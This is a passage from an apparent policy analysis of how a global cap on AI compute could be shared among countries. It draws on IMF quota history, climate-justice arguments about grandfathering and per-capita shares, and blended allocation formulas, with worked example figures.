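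Compression also rewards countries for splitting up. Two halves of a country, each with half its combined share, would together get 3.5% more than the whole before rescaling (2^0.05 times as much). The 27 EU members could get at most 18% more by signing separately than jointly if the exponent were 0.95, but up to five times as much if it were 0.5. A treaty that used strong compression would have to define who counts as a party before allocating chips.

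The choice of counterparts for the IMF's variables matters more than the formula's compression exponent. If negotiators gave population the 30% weight and holdings the 15%, the US quota before compression would fall from 6.7 million to 4.7 million H100e, and Africa's would rise from about 970,000 to 1.5 million. They could present either version as following the IMF formula.

### Mikesell's ratios

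The first IMF quota formula was designed to produce a result that had already been chosen. In April 1943 Harry Dexter White, who led the US Treasury's planning for the postwar monetary system, asked Raymond Mikesell, a young economist on his staff, to devise a formula for members' quotas. Mikesell described the episode in his memoir, *The Bretton Woods Debates* (1994).

White specified the formula's inputs, which were national income, foreign trade, and holdings of gold and dollars. He also specified the quotas it should produce for the four main wartime allies: about $2.9 billion for the United States, about half as much for Britain with its colonies, slightly less than Britain for the Soviet Union, and somewhat less again for China. The president and the secretary of state had already agreed on this order. White did not care where France ranked.

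Mikesell tried several dozen combinations of weights on a desk calculator before he found one that came close. In its final form it was

quota = (0.02*Y* + 0.05*R* + 0.10*M* + 0.10*V*) × (1 + *X* / *Y*)

where *Y* is national income, *R* gold and dollar holdings, *M* average imports, *V* the largest variation in exports and *X* average exports. At the Bretton Woods conference of 1944, which founded the IMF, Mikesell gave the delegates a long talk about the factors involved but kept the formula itself to himself. By his own account he tried to make the process look scientific, and the delegates were not fooled. The conference settled on $2.75 billion for the United States, $1.3 billion for Britain, $1.2 billion for the Soviet Union, $550 million for China and $450 million for France.

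Anyone could do the same with compute. Suppose the United States insisted on 40% of the cap. A formula that puts 44% of the weight on holdings and 56% on GDP at PPP would give it 40% and China 15.5%. If China wanted 17%, negotiators could add a third variable and adjust the weights. Each extra variable generally lets them hit one more target, so a formula with four variables and an exponent can fit many bargains.

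The formula was still useful, because Mikesell's work turned a decision about four countries into figures for more than forty, and the others could be placed by a rule instead of by haggling over each one. The Fund still wants something similar from its formula. The principles behind the 2008 version, as restated in the Diriyah Guiding Principles that the IMF (2026) published in April, are that it should "produce results that are broadly acceptable to the membership", be simple and transparent, fit the several roles of quotas, and rest on timely, good and widely available data. A compute formula that relied on holdings would have trouble meeting the data requirement.

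### China's gap and the reforms of 2008 and 2010

The calculated shares only guide the negotiations. Members decide the actual quotas in reviews held at least every five years, and they have mostly adjusted shares through ad hoc deals instead of applying the formula, according to the G20 paper. The gap between calculated and actual shares can therefore grow for years.

China's gap is the largest. Its share of world GDP rose from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026). In September 2026 it had 6.08% of IMF votes, behind Japan's 6.14%, according to HK01's *世行行長美國定、IMF總裁歐洲定 布雷頓森林體系裡中國拿到什麼* (2026), though its economy is more than four times the size of Japan's.

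Two reforms narrowed the gap after 2006. The 2008 package introduced the present formula, raised the quotas of 54 members whose shares lagged behind their economies, and tripled basic votes. The 2010 package doubled total quotas and redistributed some shares. China's share rose from 4.0% to 6.4%, moving it from sixth place to third. The US share fell only from 17.67% to 17.41%, and its share of votes stayed above the 15% needed for a veto. Congress did not approve the 2010 package until December 2015, and it took effect the following month.

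Because the total doubled, even countries that lost share got larger quotas. The US quota rose by about 97%, while China's more than tripled. The Congressional Research Service says the United States is underrepresented by choice, because it has let its share fall over time to make room for new members and limit its own financial commitment, while protecting its veto.

At the IMF, the United States gave up percentage points of its share without much trouble as long as it stayed above a threshold, and it might take the same approach in compute talks. The threshold there might be a fixed multiple of China's holdings. The adapted formula would give the United States twice as much compute as China, compared with seven times as much now, but no formula can determine how small a lead it would accept.

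Fully applying the current formula would undermine the US veto and almost give China one, according to the Boston University Global Development Policy Center's *The IMF's 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula*. It would also fail to give developing countries as a group a bigger voice, and it would put the representation of the poorest members at risk. Changing the formula also takes 85% of the votes, so the United States or a united Europe can block it (Boston University Global Development Policy Center, 2025).

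A simpler formula wouldn't remove the difficulty. In 2023 Janet Yellen, then US Treasury secretary, called for one that mainly reflected the size of economies, as *IMF aims for 'considerable progress' on quota reforms* reported. If blended GDP were the only variable and the exponent stayed at 0.95, the United States would get close to 20% of quotas and China about 16.5%, giving each a veto. If the formula used only GDP at market rates, China would probably fall just short of a veto.

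### The equal increase of 2023

In the review that ended in December 2023, IMF members avoided reallocating shares by raising every quota by 50%, a total increase of SDR 238.6 billion, or $320 billion (IMF, 2023). US Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen had backed an increase in proportion to existing quotas. According to the Bretton Woods Project (2023), a London group that monitors the Fund, the United States made any change in the shares conditional on China "respecting the roles and norms of the IMF".

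Raising every quota by the same percentage keeps countries' shares constant but widens the gaps between them, as with holdings-based quotas under a growing cap. Under the adapted compute formula, raising the cap by 50% would increase the American quota from 6.1 to 9.1 million H100e and China's from 3.0 to 4.5 million. China's share would stay at 15.1%, while the American lead would grow from 3.1 million to 4.6 million.

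Even this increase has stalled. It needs the written consent of members with 85% of the quotas. By October 29, 2025, 132 members had agreed, but they had only 72.78% of the quotas, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). China was among them. The United States was not, and the increase cannot take effect without it because it has 17.4% of the quotas. The Fund's executive board has extended the deadline repeatedly, and in May 2026 it moved the date to November 15, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026). In October Treasury Secretary Bessent was still working to get the increase through Congress, according to IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'*.

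### The next review in 2026

The current review, the seventeenth, was supposed to address quota shares. The Fund's steering committee of finance ministers and central bankers asked for proposals by June 2025, possibly including a new formula. In April 2025 the committee postponed the proposals for a year and asked only for "a set of principles to guide future discussions" (Bretton Woods Project, 2025).

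Those became the Diriyah principles, which the committee endorsed in April 2026. Under them, shares should better reflect members' positions in the world economy, the poorest members need protection, and no review should raise or cut any member's share excessively. They record disagreement about whether the 2008 formula still meets its own four tests. The members have agreed to work on a new formula, but the principles don't specify its variables, weights or date.

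The United States and China, the two largest economies, both say they want the formula reconsidered. In a written statement to the October meetings in Bangkok, Bessent said that any future change in shares should rest on a new formula. Pogled.info reports, without giving a source, that China's central bank governor asked for firm deadlines and a review of the formula. The two countries are unlikely to want the same formula. A committee amendment proposed in the US House of Representatives in April would require the American representative to oppose a larger vote for China unless China met certain criteria, though the president could waive this (US House of Representatives, 2026).

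IMF members can tolerate delay because the old quotas remain in force until they agree on new ones, which favours members that already have larger shares. A compute treaty could reverse this default, for example by applying the formula automatically to every increase in the cap unless 85% of members voted for something else. Parties with shrinking shares would resist this clause when negotiating the treaty, but after signing they couldn't block the adjustment by doing nothing.

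The voting rule would need as much care as the quotas. If votes followed compute quotas and decisions needed 85% of the vote, China's 15.1% under the adapted formula would be just enough for a veto. Reserving 5.502% of the votes as basic votes, split equally among members, would cut China's share to about 14.3%, so one government instead of two could block changes to the cap.

### Quotas that cost money and quotas that cost chips

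An IMF quota carries obligations as well as rights. A country that asks for a larger share is also offering to pay in more, and one that accepts a smaller share saves money. The United States has used this trade-off to reduce its commitment. Under a compute cap, a smaller share would only mean fewer chips, so a government would gain nothing by giving up share unless the treaty compensated it.

Negotiators could attach a duty to quotas, such as paying for the inspectors in proportion to quota size, but it would be too small to balance the benefits. If the inspectors' budget were $1 billion a year, China would pay about $150 million of it for the right to hold chips worth up to $90 billion. The duty to pay has not deterred China from seeking a larger IMF quota. The Congressional Research Service notes that China has readily increased its contributions where it could, even where they brought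 few or no extra votes.

The more serious difference is that IMF reviews never reduce a member's quota. The Fund can't change a quota without the member's consent, and it shifts shares by raising some quotas faster than others, which is possible because members can always pay in more money. A compute cap limits a stock of chips that already exists. At a cap of 20 million H100e, the adapted formula would require the United States to shut down 58% of its chips on the first day.

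A treaty could copy the Fund's method by letting the cap grow and giving the new quota to countries other than the United States. The cap would have to reach about 47 million H100e for the American share to fall from 72% to 30.4% without the United States giving up any chips. Other countries would have to build the extra 27 million while American companies added none. When total IMF quotas doubled in 2010, the American share fell by about a quarter of a percentage point.

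## Judge what is fair: equal entitlement or returns to investment

Bargaining power has settled most disputes about shares at the IMF, and it would probably settle many under a compute cap. Fairness would still matter, because governments would have to defend their quotas at home and countries that thought the division unfair could refuse to sign. There is little philosophical work on dividing compute, but since the early 1990s philosophers have argued about a similar question, how to divide the right to emit greenhouse gases under a global limit.

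A compute quota combines two valuable things, the chips and the permission to run them. An H100e costs up to $30,000 and rents for about $2 an hour. Suppose a cap made compute so scarce that the rent doubled to $4. Each chip would earn its owner an extra $17,500 a year for the same work. Across the 14.4 million H100e in the United States, that would be about $250 billion a year, enough to cover the price of all that hardware in less than two years. This extra income would come from the treaty rather than from the companies' investment in chips. Most arguments for early builders therefore support their claim to the chips much more strongly than their claim to the permission.

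### Rights from first use

The philosopher Simon Caney wrote in 2009 that no moral or political philosopher he knew of defended grandfathering. Bovens (2011) defended it in *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights*. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke held that people can come to own unowned land by working it, provided that they waste nothing and leave "enough and as good" for others. Some people fence off large plots, some fence off small ones, and some prefer to work for wages. When land begins to run short, the community stops further fencing and the farmers keep what they have, so the plots are unequal even though nobody has done anything unfair.

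Bovens makes the same argument about the atmosphere. The first factories used some of its capacity to absorb greenhouse gases and harmed nobody. Once further use would cause harm, expansion has to stop, but the early users have a claim based on what they were already using. He compares this to a village whose orchards turn out to be draining a shared water source. The village would have to cut back, but it would not divide the water equally among all residents, including those who never planted a tree. The EU likewise sets national fishing quotas partly by how much each economy depends on fishing and doesn't equalise the catch per person.

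The early builders of AI data centres can make a strong case of this kind. They bought chips on a market, took the risk that AI would not pay, and helped finance better chips for later buyers. Other countries could have invested at the same time, and many chose not to.

But they probably didn't meet Locke's condition of leaving enough and as good for others. Chip factories are sold out, so when one buyer gets a chip, another must wait. The United States has also restricted China's access to the best chips since October 2022, and people who claim a resource don't meet Locke's condition if their government keeps others from it. The objection is weaker for Europe, which could buy the chips and mostly didn't.

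The size of the claim also depends on when the limit was reached. Bovens thinks early use creates a claim only up to the point where further use began to cause harm, whether or not anyone knew it at the time. If the world passed the safe level of compute at the end of 2022, the growth estimates used earlier imply that only about 550,000 H100e existed then, under 3% of the stock in the example. If the safe level is 20 million, all the chips qualify. Nobody knows how dangerous a given stock of compute is, so the argument could support almost any American claim between these two extremes. The no-waste condition would also reduce the builders' claim, because Epoch AI estimates that 4 to 8 million of the 20 million H100e were not yet in operation at the end of 2025.

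Bovens doesn't think shares based on early use should last, even where that use was innocent. He calls it "bordering on moral madness" to fix emissions per person in India and the United States at a ratio of 1 to 100 because that was the ratio when the limit was reached. He contrasts this with a crowded lake where only existing boat owners get licences, which seems acceptable because people who miss out can take up another hobby or drive to another lake. A country shut out of industry stays poor and has no such alternative. Compute falls between these two cases, because countries without chips can rent them abroad, but only as long as the owners and their governments allow it.

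Bovens also discusses a case from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which every well in a region dries up except one. Nozick thought the owner could not charge whatever he liked if his well had survived by luck, though perhaps he could if he had looked after it better than the other owners looked after theirs. Bovens adds that credit for good care fades as the well passes to the owner's heirs. A compute cap would put every chip owner in a position like that of the last well's owner. Good management may explain why a company has so many chips, but it would not explain a doubling of their rental price on the day the treaty took effect.

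Bovens therefore ends up with shares that start unequal and converge over time. Respect for investment is one consideration, along with past pollution, basic needs, room for poor countries to develop, and waste.

### Plans made in good faith

Knight (2013), in *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering*, argues that high past emissions are one reason for a larger share, which other reasons can outweigh. He bases this defence of early users on the harm a limit would do to them. For example, a sudden limit on driving would hurt someone who bought a house an hour's drive from work more than a neighbour who cycles, though the driver has done nothing wrong.

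In Knight's main example, High and Low are equally rich, but High emits 10 tonnes a year and Low emits 5. Together they must cut to 10 tonnes. With equal shares of 5, High bears the whole cut. Knight suggests about 6 tonnes for High and 4 for Low, so that High still cuts four times as much as Low. If a third party, Poor, joins them, Poor has the strongest claim, but High should still get more than Low. He also compares Australia with Germany, which is about as rich and emits half as much per person. A limit of 6 tonnes per person would cut German emissions by a third and Australian emissions by two-thirds. Limits of 8 tonnes for Australia and 4 for Germany would cut both countries' emissions by about 56%. He assumes that poor countries first receive whatever they need to develop, so his argument mainly concerns the division among rich countries.

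Applied to compute, this argument favours users more than owners. A hospital that has built its records system around an AI model would suffer equally in Ohio or Denmark if the model disappeared. If both hospitals use chips in Virginia, their dependence is a reason to keep those chips running for existing customers, but not a reason for the United States in particular to hold the quota.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined someone who deliberately develops a taste for expensive claret and then needs more money to be as happy as before. Dworkin thought that equality doesn't require anybody to pay for the claret. Knight replies that most high emitters didn't choose their habits this way. They grew up with them, or live where a car is the only way to get to work. AI companies are also more like the claret drinker than the commuter, because a company that orders 100,000 chips has chosen to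 do so.

The companies' reasonable expectations are harder to judge. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. About 70% of the chips in the example were sold after that, in 2025, so investors had reason to expect regulation. But no government had proposed a cap on chips, so investors had little reason to expect that they would have to switch off hardware they had bought legally.

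The philosopher Axel Gosseries argues that people who lose an obviously unjust privilege deserve no compensation. Men, for example, can't ask women to compensate them for the end of discrimination at work. Knight answers that men who lose a great deal might still have a claim to compensation from men who lose little. For compute, that would mean the hardest-hit companies might claim compensation from other companies or other rich countries, but not from India or Africa.

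### Equal shares of something nobody made

Peter Singer's *One World* (2002) compares the atmosphere to a giant sink into which everybody pours waste. Nobody made the sink, and the rich countries have used most of it. Singer sees no good reason for an American to have a larger claim to the remaining room than an Indian, so he proposes equal shares per person from now on, which countries could trade. His plan ignores past emissions, which helps the rich countries. According to Caney's *Just Emissions* (2012), Singer does this purely to make agreement easier.

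Singer's argument is harder to apply to chips because people designed, made and paid for them, whereas nobody made the atmosphere. Taking a company's chips is much closer to taking its buildings than to limiting its emissions. Singer's argument would therefore be hard to use in defense of a rule that transferred 13.6 million H100e out of the United States without payment.

His argument does fit the permission to run the chips. If there is an amount of compute that the world can safely run, nobody created it and everyone bears the risk of exceeding it, so a builder has no better claim to a share of it than anyone else. A treaty could therefore let owners keep their chips and the ordinary rent but charge them for the scarcity value. If rents rose from $2 to $4 an hour, the charge on 20 million H100e would raise about $350 billion a year, or $43 for every person in the world. Countries could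 object that those who give up the most deserve something from this fund before everyone else shares it, which is a case for compensation rather than a larger quota.

Some other arguments about emissions don't carry over to compute, because emissions use up a fixed budget. Caney cites an estimate that humanity can emit about a trillion tonnes of carbon in total for an even chance of staying below 2°C of warming, and that it has already emitted about half. Rudolf Schuessler's *A Luck-Based Moral Defense of Grandfathering* (2017) rejects Bovens's argument. According to Kamminga's *The Intrinsic Justifiability of Grandfathering in Climate Politics* (2020), Schuessler compares past emissions to eating a cake, where someone who has eaten quickly isn't entitled to a larger piece of what is left. A chip takes up room under the compute cap only until it wears out, so countries that computed a lot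 in the past haven't reduced the total that remains. But they can't claim a permanent share either, since the chips behind the claim will be gone within several years.

Past computing leaves behind trained models. If an American company had to retire half its chips, it would keep every model it had trained and could run them on the other half. Caney objects to grandfathering in climate policy partly because it rewards those who caused the problem, and this lasting benefit makes the objection stronger for compute. The objection applies more to the labs that trained the most advanced models than to companies that use their chips to recommend videos or process invoices.

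The case for equal shares of the atmosphere rests on the idea that no one has a stronger claim to it than anyone else. Mathie (2022), in *Must a Just Distribution of Emissions Shares Respect Territorial Claims*, examines the objection that a large part of the Earth's capacity to absorb emissions is in forests and soils inside particular countries. This objection is more serious for compute, because every data centre stands in some country and uses its land, water and electricity. Ireland could reasonably say that the strain data centres put on its grid gives it a claim that a country without them doesn't have.

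### Who built the chips?

Anyone who claims a larger share for having built something has to show who built it. Kamminga argues that resources come from invention and that the inventors' societies are entitled to more of them. Oil was of little use until people learned to drill for it and built engines that could burn it. On this view, Western countries earned a larger share of emissions by making fossil fuels useful, not merely by burning them first. Kamminga thinks this should only be a starting point, and that the duty not to harm others and the ability to pay should also count.

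This theory fits modern chips better than it fits oil, but it doesn't give the United States the whole claim. An Nvidia processor depends on TSMC's factories in Taiwan, ASML's machines from the Netherlands and memory from South Korea. Taiwan's government put up nearly half of TSMC's founding capital in 1987. American national laboratories did much of the early work behind ASML's most advanced machines, funded first by the federal government and then by a group of chipmakers led by Intel. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which receives public funds, supported research on neural networks when few others were interested. AI models were also trained on text by millions of people around the world who weren't asked for permission.

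Countries' shares depend heavily on who counts as a builder. Nvidia keeps about three-quarters of its revenue as gross profit, so up to a quarter of the price of a chip goes to its suppliers and other production costs. If the cap were divided in the same proportion, a rough calculation gives the suppliers' countries, mostly in East Asia, as much as 5 million of the 20 million H100e, or two and a half times what China holds. A holdings-based quota, by contrast, would give Taiwan and South Korea nothing for chips they made and shipped to Virginia.

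The suppliers have already been paid, so they have no claim to the chips. TSMC sold its wafers at a price it accepted, and a baker has no claim on a restaurant that sells his bread at a profit. But this doesn't settle who should have the quota, because there was no quota when TSMC set its prices. The same reasoning weakens the owners' claim to the quota, since they paid for chips and not for a right to a share of world compute.

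The taxpayers' claim is harder to value. Most public research was open to everyone, and governments usually paid for it in the hope that others would use it. The claim is a better argument for taxing AI companies' profits than for giving Canada more chips. Kamminga admits that inventions draw on many cultures and that more people may have to count as creators. For chips, so many people count that the argument no longer strongly favours any one country.

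### Compute as one good among many

All the arguments so far assume that compute should have its own rule. Caney rejects that assumption for emissions. He favours more equality in the world, but thinks people should have equal shares of the whole package of goods that matter to them, not of each item in it. Someone with fewer emission permits can have more of something else, such as money, as long as they don't fall below a minimum of things like food and health.

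The same objection applies to the view that only the global commons should be shared equally. Caney lists other commons, including fish stocks, minerals on the deep seabed, satellite orbits and radio frequencies. Equal ownership of the commons would mean an equal share of their combined value, so it would not justify dividing the atmosphere equally on its own. The same would be true of compute.

Caney considers some exceptions from the economist James Tobin. No one thinks that a citizen could fairly have half a vote and a larger pension, because votes express equal standing. Governments sometimes give food stamps instead of cash because they don't trust people to spend cash on food, and school vouchers because parents might spend the money on themselves. Caney thinks none of these reasons applies to emissions, because emissions have no symbolic value like a vote and poor people could get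 energy from solar panels instead.

Compute could resemble the vote more than emissions do. If a country without advanced AI could not defend itself or run its own public services, money might not make up for the loss. This is the best argument for treating compute separately, and it gets stronger as AI becomes more powerful. But it supports a balance of power between states or groups of states more than equal shares per person, because the two dozen H100e that Tuvalu would get under the per-capita rule would not protect it.

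*Isolationism and the Equal per Capita View* defends equal emission shares against objections like Caney's, arguing that the bad consequences critics attribute to treating emissions separately from other issues either don't follow or don't matter. Caney's critics can also argue that negotiators who had to agree on trade, poverty and health as well as emissions might never finish. Caney replies that negotiators only need to agree on a minimum of justice, and that treating emissions alone would probably lead to deadlock too, since China and perhaps India wouldn't accept limits that ignored their development. He cites the diplomat Richard Benedick, who attributed the ozone treaty's success to linking limits on chemicals with technology transfer, financial help and the threat of trade restrictions.

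The legal scholars Posner and Sunstein (2009), in *Should Greenhouse Gas Permits be Allocated on a Per Capita Basis?*, argue that equal per capita shares balance welfare, fairness and feasibility poorly, and that insisting on them might prevent any agreement. In *Justice and Climate Change* they accept that equal shares would do much more for poor people than a rule based on existing emissions, but they think aid aimed directly at poor countries, or at poor people in them, would do better still. Posner's book with David Weisbach, *Climate Change Justice* (2010), develops the criticism at length. Caney also rejects equal shares, but finds their reasons unpersuasive.

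In the example, the per-capita rule gives China and India almost the same quota. But China's GDP per person is about $13,700 at market rates, close to the world average of $14,200, while India's is $2,800. The rule therefore doesn't direct compute to the people who are worst off.

### A guaranteed minimum

Henry Shue, an American philosopher, distinguishes between emissions that people need to survive and emissions that come from luxuries. He argues that poor people should not have to stay poor so that the rich can keep their luxuries. A fair scheme would first set aside enough emissions for everyone's subsistence and then divide the rest.

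Compute isn't a need in the way that food and heating are, because people can survive without it. But AI could become part of ordinary medicine, schooling and weather warnings, and a country without any access would then fall behind in things that people do need. A minimum would also take up little of the cap. If the treaty reserved 100 H100e for every million people, the total would be about 820,000, or 4% of the cap. Africa would be entitled to 155,000, which is 135,000 more than it has, and the extra chips would cost about $4 billion. If one H100e can write 1,000 tokens (short pieces of words) a second, the minimum would provide about 8,600 tokens, or some 6,000 words, per person per day. That is plenty for questions to a chatbot but not enough for AI agents working all day.

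The minimum leaves 96% of the cap to be divided by some other rule, so people on almost every side of this debate could accept it. But the choice of 100 is arbitrary, and governments would argue over it. Raising it to 1,000 would use 41% of the cap and bring the division much closer to a per-capita formula.

An article published by the Carnegie Council (2007) objects to a human right to subsistence emissions, arguing that a right to pollute would be hard to reconcile with people's right to an adequate environment. Shue himself has pointed out that poor people need energy, and that they need fossil fuels only because the world hasn't developed the alternatives. Similarly, a clinic in Malawi needs a reliable diagnosis more than a processor, so the treaty could guarantee access to AI services and let the chips stay wherever they run best.

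### Paying for chips instead of granting quota

If builders have a good claim to their chips and a weak one to the quota, a treaty could buy out the chips and divide the quota by another rule. Governments have done something similar in fisheries. In 2003 the United States bought out 91 trawlers on its Pacific coast, with their permits, for about $46 million. Most of the money was a loan that the remaining boats had to repay through a fee on their catch.

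Under the GDP rule at market rates, the United States would have to retire 9.2 million H100e. If it retired the oldest chips first, these would be the 3.7 million bought before 2025 and 5.5 million bought during 2025. Assuming each cost $30,000 and loses a fifth of that price every year, the older group would have about 60% of its value left and the newer group about 90%, so the loss would be about $215 billion. It would be smaller if the chips cost less than $30,000 and larger if it included buildings and power lines. The largest American technology companies will spend three times as much on data centres this year.

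The treaty would also have to settle who pays for the buyout. If countries paid in proportion to GDP, the United States would pay $56 billion, the EU $39 billion and Africa $5.6 billion. If each country paid for the quota it gained, the United States would pay nothing, the EU's bill would rise to $66 billion and Africa's to $11.5 billion. Africa would then be paying for permission to install chips that it still had to buy. The scarcity charge would be a better source of money, because it would fall on those who profit from the cap. At $350 billion a year, it would cover the buyout in about seven months. But with nearly half the chips switched off, it would raise less until the other countries had filled their quotas.

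Phasing in the quotas would be cheaper than compensating owners. If every chip could run for five years and the new quotas applied only to replacements, owners would lose hardly any hardware value. But chips bought in 2025 would run until 2030, so the shares would stay close to the present ones for most of that time. Both methods respect the investment, but a buyout changes the shares quickly at governments' expense, while a phase-in leaves countries with small holdings short of compute in the meantime.

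Compensation could replace the companies' money, but the US government would still lose a military and economic lead. No philosophical defence of early investors covers that lead, which is probably what Washington would care about most.

### Sharing what the chips produce

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) examines ways to spread the gains from AI and distinguishes three reasons for doing so. The study was written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. Some people want to speed up growth in poorer countries, and some want those countries to control their own AI. Governments may also share benefits to win partners or to persuade others to accept safety rules.

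The options are to share resources such as chips and data, to share access to AI systems, or to share money. Their usefulness depends on the reason for sharing:

| Reason for sharing | Chips | Access to AI systems | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in poorer countries | Slow, since it needs power and skills | Quick where people have the internet | Works, if it reaches people or pays for infrastructure |
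| Control over their own AI | The most direct way | Weak, because the provider can end it | Helps only if there are chips to buy or rent |
| Cooperation on safety | Spreads the hardware that the treaty limits | Can depend on compliance | Can depend on compliance |

The study did not make the judgments in the table, which apply its ideas to a compute cap. The judgments suggest that a treaty mainly meant to reduce poverty needn't move many chips. Suppose it required every country to reserve 5% of its compute for users in poorer countries. The American contribution would be 720,000 H100e, 36 times what Africa has now. If all of it served Africa, it would provide about 465 H100e per million people, compared with 13 today. The chips would stay in the United States, so Africa would not need new power stations to benefit.

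Dennis and colleagues describe several problems with benefit sharing that bear on this scheme. Sharing may be unnecessary if markets spread AI anyway, and the leading chatbots are already available in most countries. But people need devices and internet access to use them, and a cap would raise prices, making the market a less reliable way to spread AI. Sharing may also give more people access to dangerous systems, though this risk is lower for a supervised service than for chips. The most serious problem for a compute treaty is coercion, because a government that provides AI to another country's hospitals can threaten to switch it off. Having several providers in different countries would reduce this danger, as would a clause releasing recipients from the cap if a provider cut them off. Neither would make a country as independent as having its own data centres.

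The study recommends starting immediately with low-risk options, such as paying for basic digital infrastructure, and setting up a forum to discuss the rest. Governments could do this without agreeing on a cap.

### Shares for states and shares for people

Every formula in this debate gives quotas to governments, though the arguments for equal shares are about people. A ruler whose country received 100,000 H100e because of its large population could use them to surveil its people, or rent them out and keep the money. Caney would say such a state holds its rights only on behalf of its people, because states are given rights to protect people. Rasmussen likewise starts from the equal rights of individuals and gives quotas to states only because a scheme with 8 billion participants would be unmanageable.

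The objection applies just as much to grandfathering. An American holdings-based quota of 14.4 million H100e works out at 41,500 per million Americans, but Americans wouldn't share it equally. Five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute, and most of the value would go to their shareholders, some of whom live abroad. Under a GDP rule, a larger European quota would also go first to the companies that got permission to build.

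Money is easier to pass on to individuals than chips are. *Carbon Dividends*, an article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, examines whether fairness supports returning the revenue from carbon pricing to citizens in equal payments. A compute treaty could return the revenue from the scarcity charge in the same way. The $43 a year in the example would be about 1.5% of GDP per person in India and 0.05% in the United States. Governments would still have to deliver most of the payments, and some would steal them. The treaty could require independent audits and hold back the money of a country that failed them, though that would punish residents for what their government did. Paying people directly by mobile phone would avoid some of the theft, but it would miss many of the poorest, who have neither a phone nor proof of identity.

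## Blend the criteria and choose the weights

Any criterion used alone gives at least one party a quota it would refuse. Quotas based on holdings would leave Africa with 20,000 H100e, and quotas based on population would cut America's chips by 94%. With a blended formula, negotiators can argue about weights instead of principles. The arithmetic is easy, but the effects of the chosen criteria and weights on each country are hard to see until somebody calculates the quotas.

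### Holdings and population in one formula

The simplest blend comes from climate research. Raupach, Davis and colleagues (2014), in *Sharing a quota on cumulative carbon emissions*, start from the amount of carbon dioxide that the world can still emit under a given warming limit. They divide it with the formula

*sᵢ* = (1 − *w*) × *hᵢ* + *w* × *pᵢ*

where *hᵢ* is a country's share of present emissions, *pᵢ* its share of world population and *w* a "sharing index" between 0 and 1. With *w* = 0 the formula is grandfathering, and with *w* = 1 it gives equal shares per person. For a compute cap, *hᵢ* becomes the country's share of holdings.

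They judged each value of *w* by how fast regions would have to cut emissions for an even chance of staying below 2°C. The world would have to cut 5.5% a year. Under equal shares per person, Africa would have to cut 1.4% a year and North America more than 15%. With *w* = 0.5, North America would have to cut about 30% faster than under grandfathering, while Africa could cut about 70% more slowly. They concluded that a blend was the most viable option but gave no argument for any particular *w*.

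The same compromise would require a much larger cut from the United States for compute than for emissions. Americans emitted a little over three times the world average per person at the time, but the United States has 17 times the world average compute per person. With *w* = 0.5, it would have to retire 47% of its chips.

Each 0.1 increase in *w* moves a country's share by a tenth of the gap between *pᵢ* and *hᵢ*, so the United States loses 6.8 percentage points, while China gains 0.7, India 1.7 and Africa 1.9. Countries with more than the world average of 2,430 H100e per million people lose share as *w* rises, and the others gain. For carbon, Mexico was almost exactly at the average, so the choice of *w* made almost no difference to it. For compute, Britain is closest to the average, and its quota falls only from 200,000 to 170,000 H100e over the whole range of *w*.

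In the example, the American share is 72% of holdings and 4.2% of population. It falls to one half when

72 − 67.8*w* = 50, so *w* = 22 / 67.8 = 0.32

The United States would then keep 10 million H100e and retire 4.4 million. Britain, Japan and the Gulf states would together lose another 125,000. Of the quota these four parties give up, Africa would get 1.22 million H100e, India 1.09 million, China 470,000, the EU 95,000 and the rest of the world 1.66 million. China, the country that most worries the US government, would get only about a tenth of the reallocated quota.

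### Three ways to bring the United States down to half

Negotiators could reach the same American share by blending holdings with GDP instead of population. The table shows the quotas in millions of H100e at a cap of 20 million. Like all the quotas below, they are calculated from the example's inputs, and nobody has proposed them.

| Criterion blended with holdings | Its weight | United States | China | EU | India | Africa |
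|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.32 | 10.0 | 2.47 | 0.90 | 1.29 | 1.24 |
| GDP at market rates | 0.48 | 10.0 | 2.63 | 2.14 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| GDP at PPP | 0.38 | 10.0 | 2.75 | 1.58 | 0.78 | 0.42 |

China's quota hardly depends on the choice between population and GDP, because its shares of the world totals are similar. The choice matters far more to Europe, India and Africa. The EU's quota is more than twice as large under market-rate GDP as under population, while Africa's is about a fifth as large. Once the US and China had agreed on an American share, most of the remaining argument would be between Europe and the poorer countries.

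### Half population, half GDP

The European Central Bank (ECB) leaves existing holdings out. Its capital comes from the national central banks of the EU, and the capital key sets how much each contributes:

share = ½ × population share + ½ × GDP share

Germany has a little under 19% of the EU's people and about a quarter of its GDP, which gives it 21.8% of the ECB's capital key. The key uses average GDP over five years at market prices. The ECB recalculates the key every five years and whenever a country joins or leaves the EU. The national central banks receive the ECB's profits in proportion to the capital they have paid in.

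Applied to compute, the formula gives the United States (4.2 + 26.1) / 2 = 15.2% of the cap, or 3.03 million H100e. China gets 3.38 million, India and Africa about 2.1 million each, and the EU 2.35 million. The fill rate is 43%.

China comes out ahead of the United States because of the weight on population. Each percentage point of weight moved from population to GDP raises the American share by 0.22 points and barely changes the Chinese share. The two shares are equal when population has a weight of 42%, so a split of 40% population and 60% GDP would put the United States slightly ahead.

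Raupach and colleagues also tried replacing emissions with GDP in their blend. This changed the results only moderately, because rich countries tend to have large shares of both. Compute and GDP are less closely related, so the same switch changes compute quotas much more. In the halfway blend, replacing holdings with GDP produces the ECB formula, cuts the American share from 38% to 15% and raises the EU's from under 5% to almost 12%.

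### Weights that shift over time

Contraction and convergence is a climate plan from the Global Commons Institute, a small London group that the musician Aubrey Meyer helped to found in 1990. Governments would first agree on a path for total emissions (the contraction). They would then move every country's share from its present level to equal shares per person by a fixed date (the convergence). In its simplest version, *w* rises by the same amount each year:

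*w* = *t* / *T*

where *t* is the number of years since the start and *T* is the length of the transition. Raupach and colleagues describe their own formula as a simplified form of this, which divides one total instead of a path through time.

The table shows the US quota, in millions of H100e, over a ten-year convergence. In the last column, the cap grows 32.8% a year, just enough for the US quota to end where it began.

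| Year | *w* | US share | US quota, cap fixed at 20 million | US quota, growing cap |
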